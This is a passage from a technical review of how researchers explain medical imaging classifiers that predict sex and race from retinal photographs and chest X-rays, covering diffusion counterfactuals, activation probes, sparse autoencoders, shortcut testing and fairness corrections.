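Newer methods mostly use diffusion models. In training, a program adds noise to real photographs in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To generate a new photograph, the program starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little at a time.

A classifier can steer this process. At each step, the diffusion model proposes an average μ for the next, slightly cleaner image x, with a spread Σ. The program shifts the average to

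μ + sΣ∇ log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the desired class y, the gradient ∇ gives the change in pixels that would raise it fastest, and s sets the strength of the push. To keep the result close to the original photograph, the program starts from a half-noised copy instead of pure noise. It can also add a penalty for moving away from the original.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used this approach to add signs of diabetic damage to images of healthy retinas and remove them from images of diseased ones. When an ordinary classifier guided the edits, its score changed but the added lesions were hardly noticeable. They therefore added a second, robust classifier, trained to resist small changes to the pixels. Its gradients produce visible lesions,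 but it is less accurate than the ordinary one (90.0% compared with 92.4%).

A technique called cone projection combines the two classifiers' gradients. The program uses the robust classifier's gradient, but if that gradient points more than a set angle away from the ordinary classifier's, the program turns it back to that angle. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced the technique, used 30°. At 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the new class.

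The resulting pictures look much better, but it is less clear which network they explain. A direction 30° away from the ordinary gradient has a component perpendicular to that gradient that is half as long as the whole, and this component comes from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the two networks' gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so the robust classifier almost always influenced the result. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), Väth, Frühwald and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so the features that appeared must have come from the robust classifier.

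This is a serious problem for attributes that experts cannot see. Researchers could avoid it by explaining only the robust classifier, but training discourages that classifier from using fragile patterns, which may be part of what the more accurate network detects.

### Could ophthalmologists spot the generated retinas?

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested their images on six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers. In each trial, participants saw two real photographs and a generated image for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the generated image. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With images from an older method, which drew artificial-looking lines and waves, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time.

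In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether retinas showed diabetic damage that would need a referral. They were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones, so adding lesions evidently made a retina look diseased to them, and removing lesions made it look healthy. But the test used only 20 generated images, and the researchers had picked ones that more than half of the participants in the first test had mistaken for real, so the result describes the method's better images.

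The same test would not work for sex. Ophthalmologists guess sex from these images no better than chance, so they could not say whether a generated eye looks more male. They could still judge whether it looks real, but that is a much weaker requirement.

The method did less well on cross-sectional OCT scans. Ophthalmologists picked out the generated scan 66.7% of the time when it was meant to look healthy. When the model removed disease from a badly damaged retina, it filled the cavities with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the retina's normal thickness. A classifier that responds mostly to the texture inside the layers could classify such a scan as healthy, but a doctor would notice the abnormal thickness at once.

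### Altering tissue slides

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, present MoPaDi, a tool that edits a summary of the image instead of steering each step with gradients. An encoder summarizes a small tile of a tissue slide as 512 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to redraw the tile from them. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the same numbers. To make a counterfactual, MoPaDi shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the score for the other class and redraws the tile, starting from the original tile's noise so that unrelated details stay in place.

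A slide contains many tiles, but often only the patient as a whole has a label. MoPaDi's classifier therefore learns how much weight to give each tile, and the tool alters the tiles that contributed most to the prediction. Pathologists then compare the original and altered tiles and describe which features appear or disappear.

One of the main tests concerned microsatellite instability, a result of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors choose treatment for bowel cancer. Žigutytė and colleagues separated the edits into changes of staining and changes of tissue structure, and found that structure accounted for most of the shift in the predictions. This addresses the worry that the network relied on differences in how hospitals stain their slides. The network could still have used other traces of the hospital, because its training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where Howard and colleagues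 could identify the hospital even after correcting for stain.

The tool explains classifiers that work from the 512 numbers its own encoder produces. Chen and colleagues' networks, which predicted sex and race from tissue, use 384 numbers from a different encoder. Explaining them this way would first require training a diffusion model to redraw tissue from those 384 numbers.

### Changing one property of the vessels

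In all these methods, the generator determines what an edit can look like, and people work out afterwards what changed. In *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis*, Su, Meidinger and colleagues (2026) instead choose the change in advance. A program marks the vessels in a retinal photograph and splits them into 200 to 500 short pieces, each described by a Bézier curve. Each curve has two end points and two inner points that bend it to one side or the other.

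To make a vessel more winding, the program moves the two inner points sideways in opposite directions by 0.15αL, where L is the straight-line distance between the ends and α is 1, 2 or 4. This bends the piece into an S but keeps its ends in place, so the vessels remain connected. In separate edits, the program narrows all vessels to 85%, 70% or 55% of their width, or deletes 10%, 20% or 30% of the pieces. A diffusion model then generates one photograph from the altered vessel map and another from the unaltered one, and a classifier for diabetic eye disease scores both. Comparing two generated photographs removes much of the generator's own effect on the score.

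To control for errors in the generated images, Su and colleagues also deleted random pixels from the vessel map and repeated the procedure. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of disease for 97 healthy eyes that started with a low probability and whose images passed a quality filter.

| Edit | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More winding vessels | +0.011 | +0.136 | +0.625 |
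| Narrower vessels | −0.026 | −0.009 | −0.020 |
| Missing pieces | −0.014 | −0.009 | −0.011 |
| Missing pixels (control) | −0.010 | −0.037 | −0.036 |

Across all 500 healthy eyes, the strongest winding raised the probability by 0.432. In these results, only the effect of winding grows with the strength of the edit, although Su and colleagues say this of all three kinds of edit.

Of the 20 vessel measurements that Su and colleagues compared, total length was the most useful for predicting the disease, but deleting almost a third of the vessel pieces hardly changed the classifier's score. The classifier may not use length, even though length differs between healthy and diseased eyes. Or the generator may have drawn some of the missing vessels back in, because part of its input still came from the original map.

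The winding result has weaknesses too. The strongest setting bends a straight piece of vessel sideways by about 17% of its length and also makes it about 26% longer. Few real eyes can have vessels like that all over the retina. The control shows that damaged vessel maps don't raise the score in general, but it doesn't test how the classifier responds to other, equally strange vessels. The effect also depended heavily on the generator's settings. When the text prompt named the disease, the average effect across the 500 eyes fell from 0.432 to 0.079.

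For stroke, the strongest winding raised the predicted probability from 0.001 to 0.338 and the control had no significant effect, but this result comes from only 17 eyes. For Alzheimer's disease, the control also raised the probability, so that result is weak evidence for an effect specific to winding.

Su and colleagues' approach could help answer the question Delavari and colleagues left open. Researchers could add or remove vessel branches in realistic numbers and see whether the score of a network that predicts sex changes. They would need to check that the generator draws the branches correctly, for example by counting them in the finished images.

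### Checking that the edit means what it seems to mean

A generator can only show cues that it can draw. Part of the signal for race in X-rays lies in very fine detail, which a generator may smooth away. Researchers can test for this by having the generator redraw the test images without edits and measuring the classifier's AUROC on the results. If it is lower than on the original images, the generator has lost part of the signal. With StylEx, they should use a second classifier for this test, because the generator is trained to preserve the first one's scores and may do so without preserving the original cues.

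For the same reason, a StylEx picture could contain a faint pattern that changes the score while people notice only the eyeliner. Väth and colleagues check for this by giving the altered images to other classifiers trained on the same data. If only the original classifier's prediction changes, the edit probably exploits a quirk of that network. If the other predictions change too, the result is less conclusive, because different networks can use the same patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. A more convincing check would be to copy only the visible change onto a real photograph, for instance by painting on eyeliner, and see whether the score changes as much.

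An edit can also change several properties at once. When Ilanchezian and colleagues loosened the penalty for departing from the original image, the model removed lesions more thoroughly but also changed the vessels. But with the strictest penalty they report, 27% of attempts to make a diseased eye look healthy failed to change the classifier's decision. Measuring the vessels, optic disc and colours before and after an edit would show what else had changed.

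In the worst case, the altered picture shows a different person's eye. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in OCT scans. The study used three methods that edit a scan to match a written description, and 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. One network was used to check whether two scans showed the same eye, and another to check whether the predicted sex had stayed the same. Four clinically trained readers also compared pairs of scans without knowing which method had produced them.

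All three methods gave realistic scans. But when the researchers chose settings only for realism and success of the edit, readers more often than not judged that SDEdit's scans showed a different eye from the original. With the other two methods, readers recognized the same eye about as well as they did in pairs of real scans. Weaker edits preserved identity much better and were only slightly less realistic. Classifier-guided diffusion methods may also fail to preserve identity because, like SDEdit, they start from a partly noised copy of the original, but Posada and colleagues did not test them.

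The check needs adjustment when the edit is supposed to change the sex. The sex network can't then be used to judge the edit, and the same-eye network may reject a correct edit, because the vessels that identify an eye may also differ between men and women. Researchers could compare these edits with equally strong ones that leave the sex unchanged. If the same-eye network rejects both equally often, the generator is probably changing the eye for reasons unrelated to sex.

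## Looking inside the network: what it represents and what it uses

Heat maps and altered images relate a network's output to its input. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between the two. In a network that predicts sex from the retina, they would like to find an internal feature that stands for something in the eye, such as richly branching vessels. But a network can represent an attribute, meaning that a program can read it from the activations, without using it to produce the output. This distinction matters most in networks that detect disease, because their activations often reveal a patient's race or sex too.

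### Probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

Suppose a network detects an eye disease, and one of its layers has only two units. The network adds their activations to get its disease score.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Disease score (unit 1 + unit 2) | Sex probe (unit 1 − unit 2) | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | woman |
| Healthy man | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | man |
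| Diseased woman | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 | woman + disease |
| Diseased man | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | man + disease |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network's weights. Here, a probe that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 identifies sex perfectly. The disease score is the same for men and women, however, so the activations encode sex but the score doesn't depend on it. If the network instead computed the score as 1.5 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2, the healthy man would score 5 and the healthy woman 3. Sex would then affect the score, but the probe would be just as accurate.

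A concept vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept. The men's average is (4, 2) and the women's is (2, 4), so the direction for "male" is the difference, (2, −2). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a test that takes a small step along a concept vector and checks whether the network's score rises. A step of (0.1, −0.1) leaves the sum of the two units unchanged but raises the alternative score by 0.1. The test can therefore detect whether the network uses a concept, which the probe can't.

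Researchers have to choose the concept and supply examples of it. For a network that predicts sex, they could take one set of photographs with many vessel branches and another with few, as counted by Delavari and colleagues' program, and test whether a step towards "many branches" raises the score for "male". The direction would also reflect any other difference between the two sets, such as image sharpness.

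With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. In the example, both units rise with disease and vary with sex, so neither has a single meaning. The autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a larger set. Three features are enough here: (1, 3) for "woman", (3, 1) for "man" and (2, 2) for "disease". The diseased man's activations are (3, 1) + (2, 2) = (5, 3).

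To find such features, a program turns the activations a into feature strengths f, none of them negative, and then turns these back into an approximation â. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term keeps the approximation close to the original. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty. In practice, the set may contain thousands of features.

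The autoencoder returns numbered features, and a person or an AI model has to name each one by looking at the photographs that activate it most. This is hard for a hidden attribute. An ophthalmologist who looked at the ten retinas that most activate a feature for "male" would see nothing unusual in them. An AI model might notice more, but the one Shen and colleagues built to compare sets of X-rays was often wrong even about known differences.

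### Naming features in a model of the retina

In *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models*, Fineschi, Panic and colleagues (2026) tried to interpret the activations of RET-CLIP, a model trained on retinal photographs and their clinical reports. They studied age-related macular degeneration (AMD) using 3,931 pairs of left- and right-eye photographs from 448 people. They worked directly with the model's 512 activations for each eye and did not train a sparse autoencoder.

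Classifiers trained on these activations detected both the disease and its late stages with an AUROC of about 0.90. The researchers then used SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input, to find the three activations that mattered most consistently for each task. They compared these six activations with clinicians' grades of the eyes and looked at the photographs in which each activation was highest.

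All six correlated with the severity of the disease, with coefficients as strong as −0.69 and 0.68. Most were also associated with particular signs, such as changes in pigment or the size of the yellowish deposits called drusen. One correlated strongly with the tissue loss and new blood vessels of late AMD. None was associated with glaucoma, which suggests that they don't just respond to any eye disease.

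The six activations can therefore be linked to known signs, but it is less clear that any of them has a single meaning. Several correlated with the same signs, and the maps of where they were strongest often overlapped. The researchers selected activations that helped to detect the disease, and these usually vary with how advanced it is, so a correlation with severity was almost certain. Age could also explain part of the correlation, because AMD becomes more common with age and retinal photographs reveal age. Fineschi and colleagues call the interpretation exploratory, and they did not test how changing an activation would affect the prediction.

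The names for activations in this study came from a list of signs that ophthalmologists already grade. Researchers have no comparable list for sex, only a few weak differences between male and female retinas in vessels, colour and shape. An activation that responds to something other than these known signs would remain unnamed, even if it was very important for the prediction.

### Two networks with a secret rule

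Whether people can work out what a network does by looking inside it is easier to check if somebody already knows the answer. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, set two such challenges in 2023. In one, a small image network sorted handwritten digits into two classes by a secret rule. In the other, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, sorted pairs of numbers by another secret rule.

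Casper used a compact rule to label the data for each of two networks, an image network and a transformer. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn recovered the image network's rule, which depended on how closely a picture matched a template. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover a compact rule from the transformer's workings. A simple rule behind the labels therefore does not guarantee a simple mechanism in the network that learns them.

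The success with the image network is encouraging, but the solvers knew that somebody had written a rule, and Casper could tell them whether they had found it. Nobody can confirm an explanation of the retinal prediction in this way. There may also be no short rule to find if the network adds up a hundred weak cues.

### Race in the activations of disease networks

Gichoya and colleagues trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays, then found that a probe applied to the network could predict the patient's race. They concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses without anyone intending it.

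In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test on the same patients and added the comparisons needed to interpret it. They trained the same kind of probe on the activations of four networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the other two in the Stanford X-rays.

| Network that supplied the activations | White | Asian | Black |
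|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network in the third row was not trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to recognise race in them. The probe can still predict race from its activations because the X-rays contain information about race and the network's calculations preserve some of it. Even random calculations preserve a good deal. A successful probe on a disease network is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about race, let alone that its diagnoses depend on it.

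Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 higher than the probe on the disease network had achieved, while its detection of disease hardly changed. Race and disease varied along different directions in its activations. This is some evidence that the diagnoses make little use of race. But the researchers found small shifts between racial groups in the disease scores and warn that their method could miss weak links.

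The result for disease networks may not carry over to foundation models, which developers train on large image collections to serve many purposes. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared one such model's activations between the sexes and between racial groups, and found differences in ten of twelve comparisons. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these differences were more pronounced than in a network trained only to detect disease.

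How well a probe predicts race also depends heavily on the study's design. Sutariya and Petersen obtained an AUROC of 0.64 on X-rays from Boston and 0.62 on X-rays from Stanford, while Glocker and colleagues obtained about 0.78.

| | Glocker and colleagues | Sutariya and Petersen |
|---|---|---|
| Racial groups | Asian, Black, White | also Hispanic |
| X-rays per patient | all | one |
| Training X-rays | 76,205 (Stanford) or 110,280 (Boston) | 34,400 (Boston) |
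| Main test set | patients as they occur | similar numbers of each disease in each group |

Each of these differences could lower the AUROC. A fourth group makes the task harder, fewer X-rays make the probe worse, and balancing the diseases removes a clue to race. Sutariya and Petersen also randomly flipped and rotated the X-rays during training, which makes some cues less useful. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the lower figure doesn't show that newer disease networks contain less information about race. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.90 on the simpler task of telling Black from White patients, depending on which of six networks supplied the activations.

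*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a probe on a foundation model with three radiologists who had more than ten years' experience. The probe was better than the radiologists at judging sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The comparison supplies some of the evidence that Gichoya and colleagues lacked. The radiologists had no practice beforehand, so the study does not show how well they could learn to do this.

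### Testing whether a network uses an attribute

If a network uses age as a shortcut, making age harder to read from its activations should change its pattern of errors. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) based a test on this idea in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 versions of a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Each version had a second output that predicted age. During training, the researchers multiplied this output's influence on the shared layers by a positive number, which strengthened the information about age in those layers, or by a negative number, which weakened it.

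In every version of the network, the researchers then measured how many years off a probe for age was and how much the network's error rates varied with the patient's age. A negative correlation between the two means that error rates vary less with age in versions that contain less information about age, which they take as the sign of a shortcut. They ran the experiment on three sets of training data.

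| Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original (patients with effusion 3 years older on average) | −0.22 |
| Skewed (11 years older) | −0.67 |
| Balanced for age | 0.12 (not significant) |

The network used the shortcut only when it helped on the training data. The clearest evidence comes from versions that encoded age about equally well, with probes that were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among these, error rates differed by 1.6% per decade of age in versions trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data. This difference would not have been visible from the probes alone.

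Brown and colleagues also found signs that a network for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. A network for skin conditions missed more acne in older patients, but the correlation with age information was −0.18 and not quite significant (p = 0.07), so they attribute the uneven errors to something other than a shortcut. That distinction is fragile, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treat as a sign of a shortcut for effusion.

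Other studies have created a shortcut on purpose. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) showed that networks can predict sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians ordinarily cannot do. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on scans in which sex was linked to the diagnosis, and tested them on scans in which the link was reversed. Performance fell markedly. The fall was smaller when race was linked to the diagnosis, but the data included only 85 Black participants, too few for a strong link. These experiments show that a network can use an attribute that doctors don't see in the scan, but not how often this happens with ordinary training data.

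*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* used a more extreme version of the same design. All but 50 of the 10,000 chest X-rays in the training set showed either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The resulting network clearly relied on sex, since on balanced test data it was right for only 26% of the patients in its worst group. Yet a probe could predict sex from its activations barely better than from those of a network trained on balanced data (AUROC 0.92 compared with 0.91). With a second type of network the gap was larger (0.88 compared with 0.76), so probes are sometimes informative, but nobody could know in advance when to trust them.

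The researchers also removed the probe's direction from the activations. This barely changed the predictions, even though the network depended heavily on sex. A real layer can have thousands of units, and many directions can carry the same information, so the network loses little when one is removed. The lack of change after removing a single direction is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the attribute.

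The researchers' own test, OSCAR, uses heat maps to rank the regions of an image by their importance to three networks: the suspect network, a network that predicts sex, and a disease network trained on balanced data. If the suspect network's ranking resembles the sex network's more than the balanced network's ranking can account for, the suspect network probably uses sex. The correlation that remained after accounting for the balanced network was about 0.9 for the network with the extreme training set, and it fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the data. The test suits hidden attributes because nobody has to recognise the cue, but it has the usual limits of heat maps.

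Kim and colleagues removed attributes more thoroughly by subtracting from every activation the part that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, rather than only the direction that one probe found. For sex, this makes each unit's average activation almost equal for men and women. They then trained a new classifier on what remained and measured how much worse it detected ten findings in chest X-rays from Boston.

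| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Loss of AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read mattered least. The loss depended much more on how strongly the attribute was associated with the findings. Heart failure often comes with fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, which are among the findings, so information about heart failure helps predict them.

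The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so the small losses for sex and race have two possible explanations. The original classifier may have ignored the attribute, or it may have used the attribute and the new classifier found a substitute. The subtraction also removes only what a linear formula can find. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining activations with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. These figures are higher than the linear probe's before the removal because a neural network can also detect nonlinear patterns. When the researchers repeated the test for five attributes with a method that removes those patterns too, removing sex and race again had the smallest effects.

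*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. Yang and colleagues trained thousands of disease networks with different methods and settings, and found that networks whose activations contained more demographic information had larger differences in error rates between groups. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. But the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a setting can affect both, for instance by making the network learn more from its training data in general. Also, Kim and colleagues measured AUROC, while Yang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed cutoff, and two groups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates.

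### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a network separates sick from healthy patients equally well in two groups, so the AUROC within each group is the same, but every score in the second group is 0.1 higher. If a hospital treats every score above 0.5 as a sign of disease, the second group will have more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). They tested 117 classifiers, built on nine networks, at the hospitals in Boston and Stanford. No classifier showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly between the groups for 107 of the 117 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. Among X-rays without the finding, the groups with the highest and lowest rates typically differed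 by 12 false alarms per 100 in Boston and 6 per 100 at Stanford.

The study could have missed moderate differences in AUROC. In the Boston data, a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to be distinguished from chance, even before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also point out that because each group's AUROC is an estimate, the gap between the best and worst groups would be above zero even if all groups were truly equal. They expect chance alone to produce a gap of about 0.046 in the Boston data.

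Kim and colleagues also report an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between racial groups at the same hospital, and found that removing race from the activations did not narrow it. If much of the gap is due to chance, removing information from the activations could not have narrowed it much.

The uneven false alarms do not prove that the classifiers use race. One group's scores may be higher because more of its patients have some other condition that resembles the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues saw the same pattern with a network whose weights were random, so the pattern doesn't require a network that has learned to extract race. It could still depend on information about race that remains in the random network's output, which the classifier on top can use.

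### Removing an attribute when nobody knows its basis

A hospital may want to keep race from influencing diagnoses even though no one yet knows how networks recognise it. Developers can alter the images, change the training, erase information about race from the activations, or correct the network's decisions without changing the network itself. None of these methods requires identifying the cue, but each has drawbacks.

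Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs and, in a separate test, blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. They also tried evening out the contrast. The table shows the results on X-rays from Stanford, which supplied no training data.

| Preparation of the X-ray | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
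| Blacked out around the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Cropping barely worsened the diagnoses but removed only about a quarter of the probe's margin above chance. Blacking out removed almost half of that margin and made the diagnoses noticeably worse. On new X-rays from Boston, where the training data came from, neither method made much difference to the prediction of race. We would expect this if information about race is spread over the whole chest.

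Another option is augmentation, or randomly changing the training images, for example by rotating them or altering their brightness. The network then gains little from cues that these changes disturb. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, report that augmentation made networks fairer and reduced their ability to detect race and other demographic attributes. But the same changes can also disturb signs of disease. A network trained on mirrored X-rays, for instance, gains less from learning which side the heart should be on.

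Developers can also reduce the influence of the image regions that a shortcut depends on. *Localising Shortcut Learning* tested this with the OSCAR maps. On photographs of faces, where a network had learned to use gender to predict hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% with one type of network and fell slightly with another. The method works when the cue occupies its own region, but the signs of sex in an X-ray overlap with the signs of disease.

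Erasing a direction from the activations doesn't require retraining the main network. But Kim and colleagues could still recover sex and race afterwards, and *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, notes that traces of an attribute may survive erasure. Erasing more attributes can also make the diagnoses less accurate. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, the AUROC for the findings fell by 0.026, and the gaps between the sexes and between age groups stayed the same.

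Discouraging a network from encoding the attribute during training changes the network more deeply, and the loss in performance varies from case to case. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, weakening the encoding of age made errors in detecting effusion slightly more even across ages but lowered overall performance. In detecting an enlarged heart, some versions of the model were fairer with respect to race and just as accurate.

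Yang and colleagues found that such corrections work well at the hospital that supplied the training data but not reliably at others. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute they examined, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at new ones. The fairer networks also gave probabilities that matched the true rates of disease less evenly across groups. The networks with the least demographic information in their activations were often the fairest at new hospitals, so measuring that information is useful in practice even though its presence doesn't show that a network uses it.

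Finally, a hospital can count a network's errors separately for each racial group, whatever cue causes them. It needs reliable records of race and enough patients in each group. It should also use its own patients, because data pooled from several hospitals can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. If false alarms are more common in one group, the hospital can set a separate cutoff for each group. This leaves the network unchanged, but the hospital must use race explicitly in every decision, and raising a group's cutoff to reduce false alarms will also miss more cases of disease in that group.

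## Judging whether a prediction has been explained, and what failure shows about interpretability

Researchers have linked the prediction of sex from images of the retina to blood vessels and colours, and the prediction of race from X-rays to bone, grey levels and the patient's position. None of these findings fully explains a prediction, but some come closer than others. To compare them, it helps to say what a full explanation would have to achieve.

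### Five criteria

1. Researchers have located the cue in the image.
2. They have named it precisely enough for someone else to measure it.
3. It differs between the groups in images that played no part in finding it.
4. Changing it changes the network's output.
5. A simple model that receives only the named cues predicts the attribute as well as the network does.

An explanation can meet all five criteria even if experts don't see the cue. Hardly anyone notices the colour fringes that camera lenses leave in ordinary photographs, but researchers could still name them, remove them and see the network's errors increase.

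| Criterion | Sex in retinal photographs | Race in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Located | Mostly: optic disc, vessels, macula | No: many regions contain part of the signal |
| Named | Partly: vessel branching, darkness around the disc, colour, course of an artery | Partly: mix of greys, bone, height of the collarbones |
| Differs between groups | Yes, but only slightly | Yes for the mix of greys, less clear for the rest |
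| Drives the network | Untested for most of the named features | Yes for bone and collarbones, in generated images |
| Recovers the accuracy | About 17% | About 5% |

(The percentages come from a calculation explained below.)

For the retina, the evidence for the third criterion mostly concerns different features from the evidence for the fourth. Vessel branching differs between the sexes, but Delavari and colleagues did not test whether it affects their network. The visibility of vessels in the choroid affected Lang and colleagues' network, but how this visibility differs between the sexes is unclear. Colour comes closest to meeting both criteria.

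For race, the height of the collarbones arguably meets both criteria, because it affects the network and reflects an imaging view that staff used at different rates for different groups. But the view alone predicts race barely better than chance, so this cue explains almost nothing about how the network predicts race. The fifth criterion is meant to exclude such cues.

A heat map can meet only the first criterion. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that such maps rarely separate the causes of a prediction from things that merely accompany them, so a doctor may infer a mechanism that does not exist.

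### How much of the accuracy the named features recover

The best result from named retinal features is an AUROC of 0.78, which Yamashita and colleagues obtained from measurements of vessels, disc and colour. Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97. Each further step in AUROC requires more information as the value approaches 1, so the named features capture less of the information the network uses than their share of its improvement over chance (0.28 of 0.47, or 60%) suggests.

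Separations are a better basis for comparison. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the formula for weak cues can be turned round:

D = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

An AUROC of 0.78 gives D = 1.41 × 0.772 = 1.09, and 0.97 gives D = 1.41 × 1.881 = 2.66. The squared separations of independent cues add up, so the share that the named features recover is

1.09² / 2.66² = 1.19 / 7.08 ≈ 17%.

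A network would need about six independent sets of cues, each as informative as the named features, to reach an AUROC of 0.97. If the network uses everything in the named features and the rest of its evidence is independent of them, its AUROC would still be about 0.96 when comparing only men and women with the same values on those features.

The 17% is a rough figure. The 0.78 comes from 112 eyes of young adults in Japan, while the 0.97 comes from thousands of mostly white British volunteers aged 40 and over. Given sampling error alone, the 0.78 could be between about 0.69 and 0.87, which would make the share between 7% and 36%, and the choice of network affects the share just as much.

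| Named features | Network | Share of squared separation |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita and colleagues, 0.78 | Poplin and colleagues, 0.97 | 17% |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 0.78 | Betzler and colleagues, single photographs, 0.87 | 47% |
| Delavari and colleagues' five features, at most 0.65 | Their own network, 0.73 | at most 40% |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, 0.65 | Gichoya and colleagues, X-rays, 0.95 | 5% |

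The known features seem to explain more of a network's performance when the network is weaker. Weak networks are not necessarily easier to understand, because the calculation compares only amounts of information, and they may have learned different cues.

A better test would be to measure the named features in the same photographs that the network scores, fit a simple model to those features, and check whether its predictions match the network's for individual people as well as on average. Nobody has reported this test for a strong network that predicts sex from the retina.

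### From an unexplained prediction to a limit on interpretability

Dieck and colleagues thought that the features they had not found might be inconceivable to people. An argument for that view, and for a general limit on interpretability, needs several steps:

1. The network predicts the attribute from the person's body, not from equipment or a leak in the data.
2. Researchers have tried the main methods of finding out how it does so.
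3. The features they have named recover only a small part of its accuracy.
4. If people could understand the basis of the prediction, these efforts would have revealed it.
5. Therefore people can't understand the basis of this prediction.
6. Other networks, especially more capable ones, rely on similar patterns.
7. Therefore interpretability can't fully explain such networks.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong for sex and somewhat weaker for race, where the way staff take the X-ray may contribute. The third premise is true on present evidence, though the share is uncertain.

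The second is only half true. Different teams have applied different methods to different networks. The most informative experiment for the retina is to change a measured feature by a realistic amount and have the network score the image again, but no one has yet done this for vessel branching.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Delavari et al. and Yamashita et al. each screened their candidate features on only about a hundred photographs. A search this small could easily miss most of what a network detects, even if every cue had a simple name.

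The sixth premise generalises from a few image classifiers. Each answers one narrow question about one kind of picture, and people rarely practise answering that question. The premise needs evidence from other kinds of network.

### Not found, not nameable or not short

Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, they are compatible with three different conclusions.

The modest conclusion is that researchers have not yet found the basis of the prediction. It would gain support if the AUROC from named features kept rising as researchers measured more features in more people. Larger studies that added many new measurements without raising the AUROC would count against it. Obvious features to try include the shape of the pit at the fovea.

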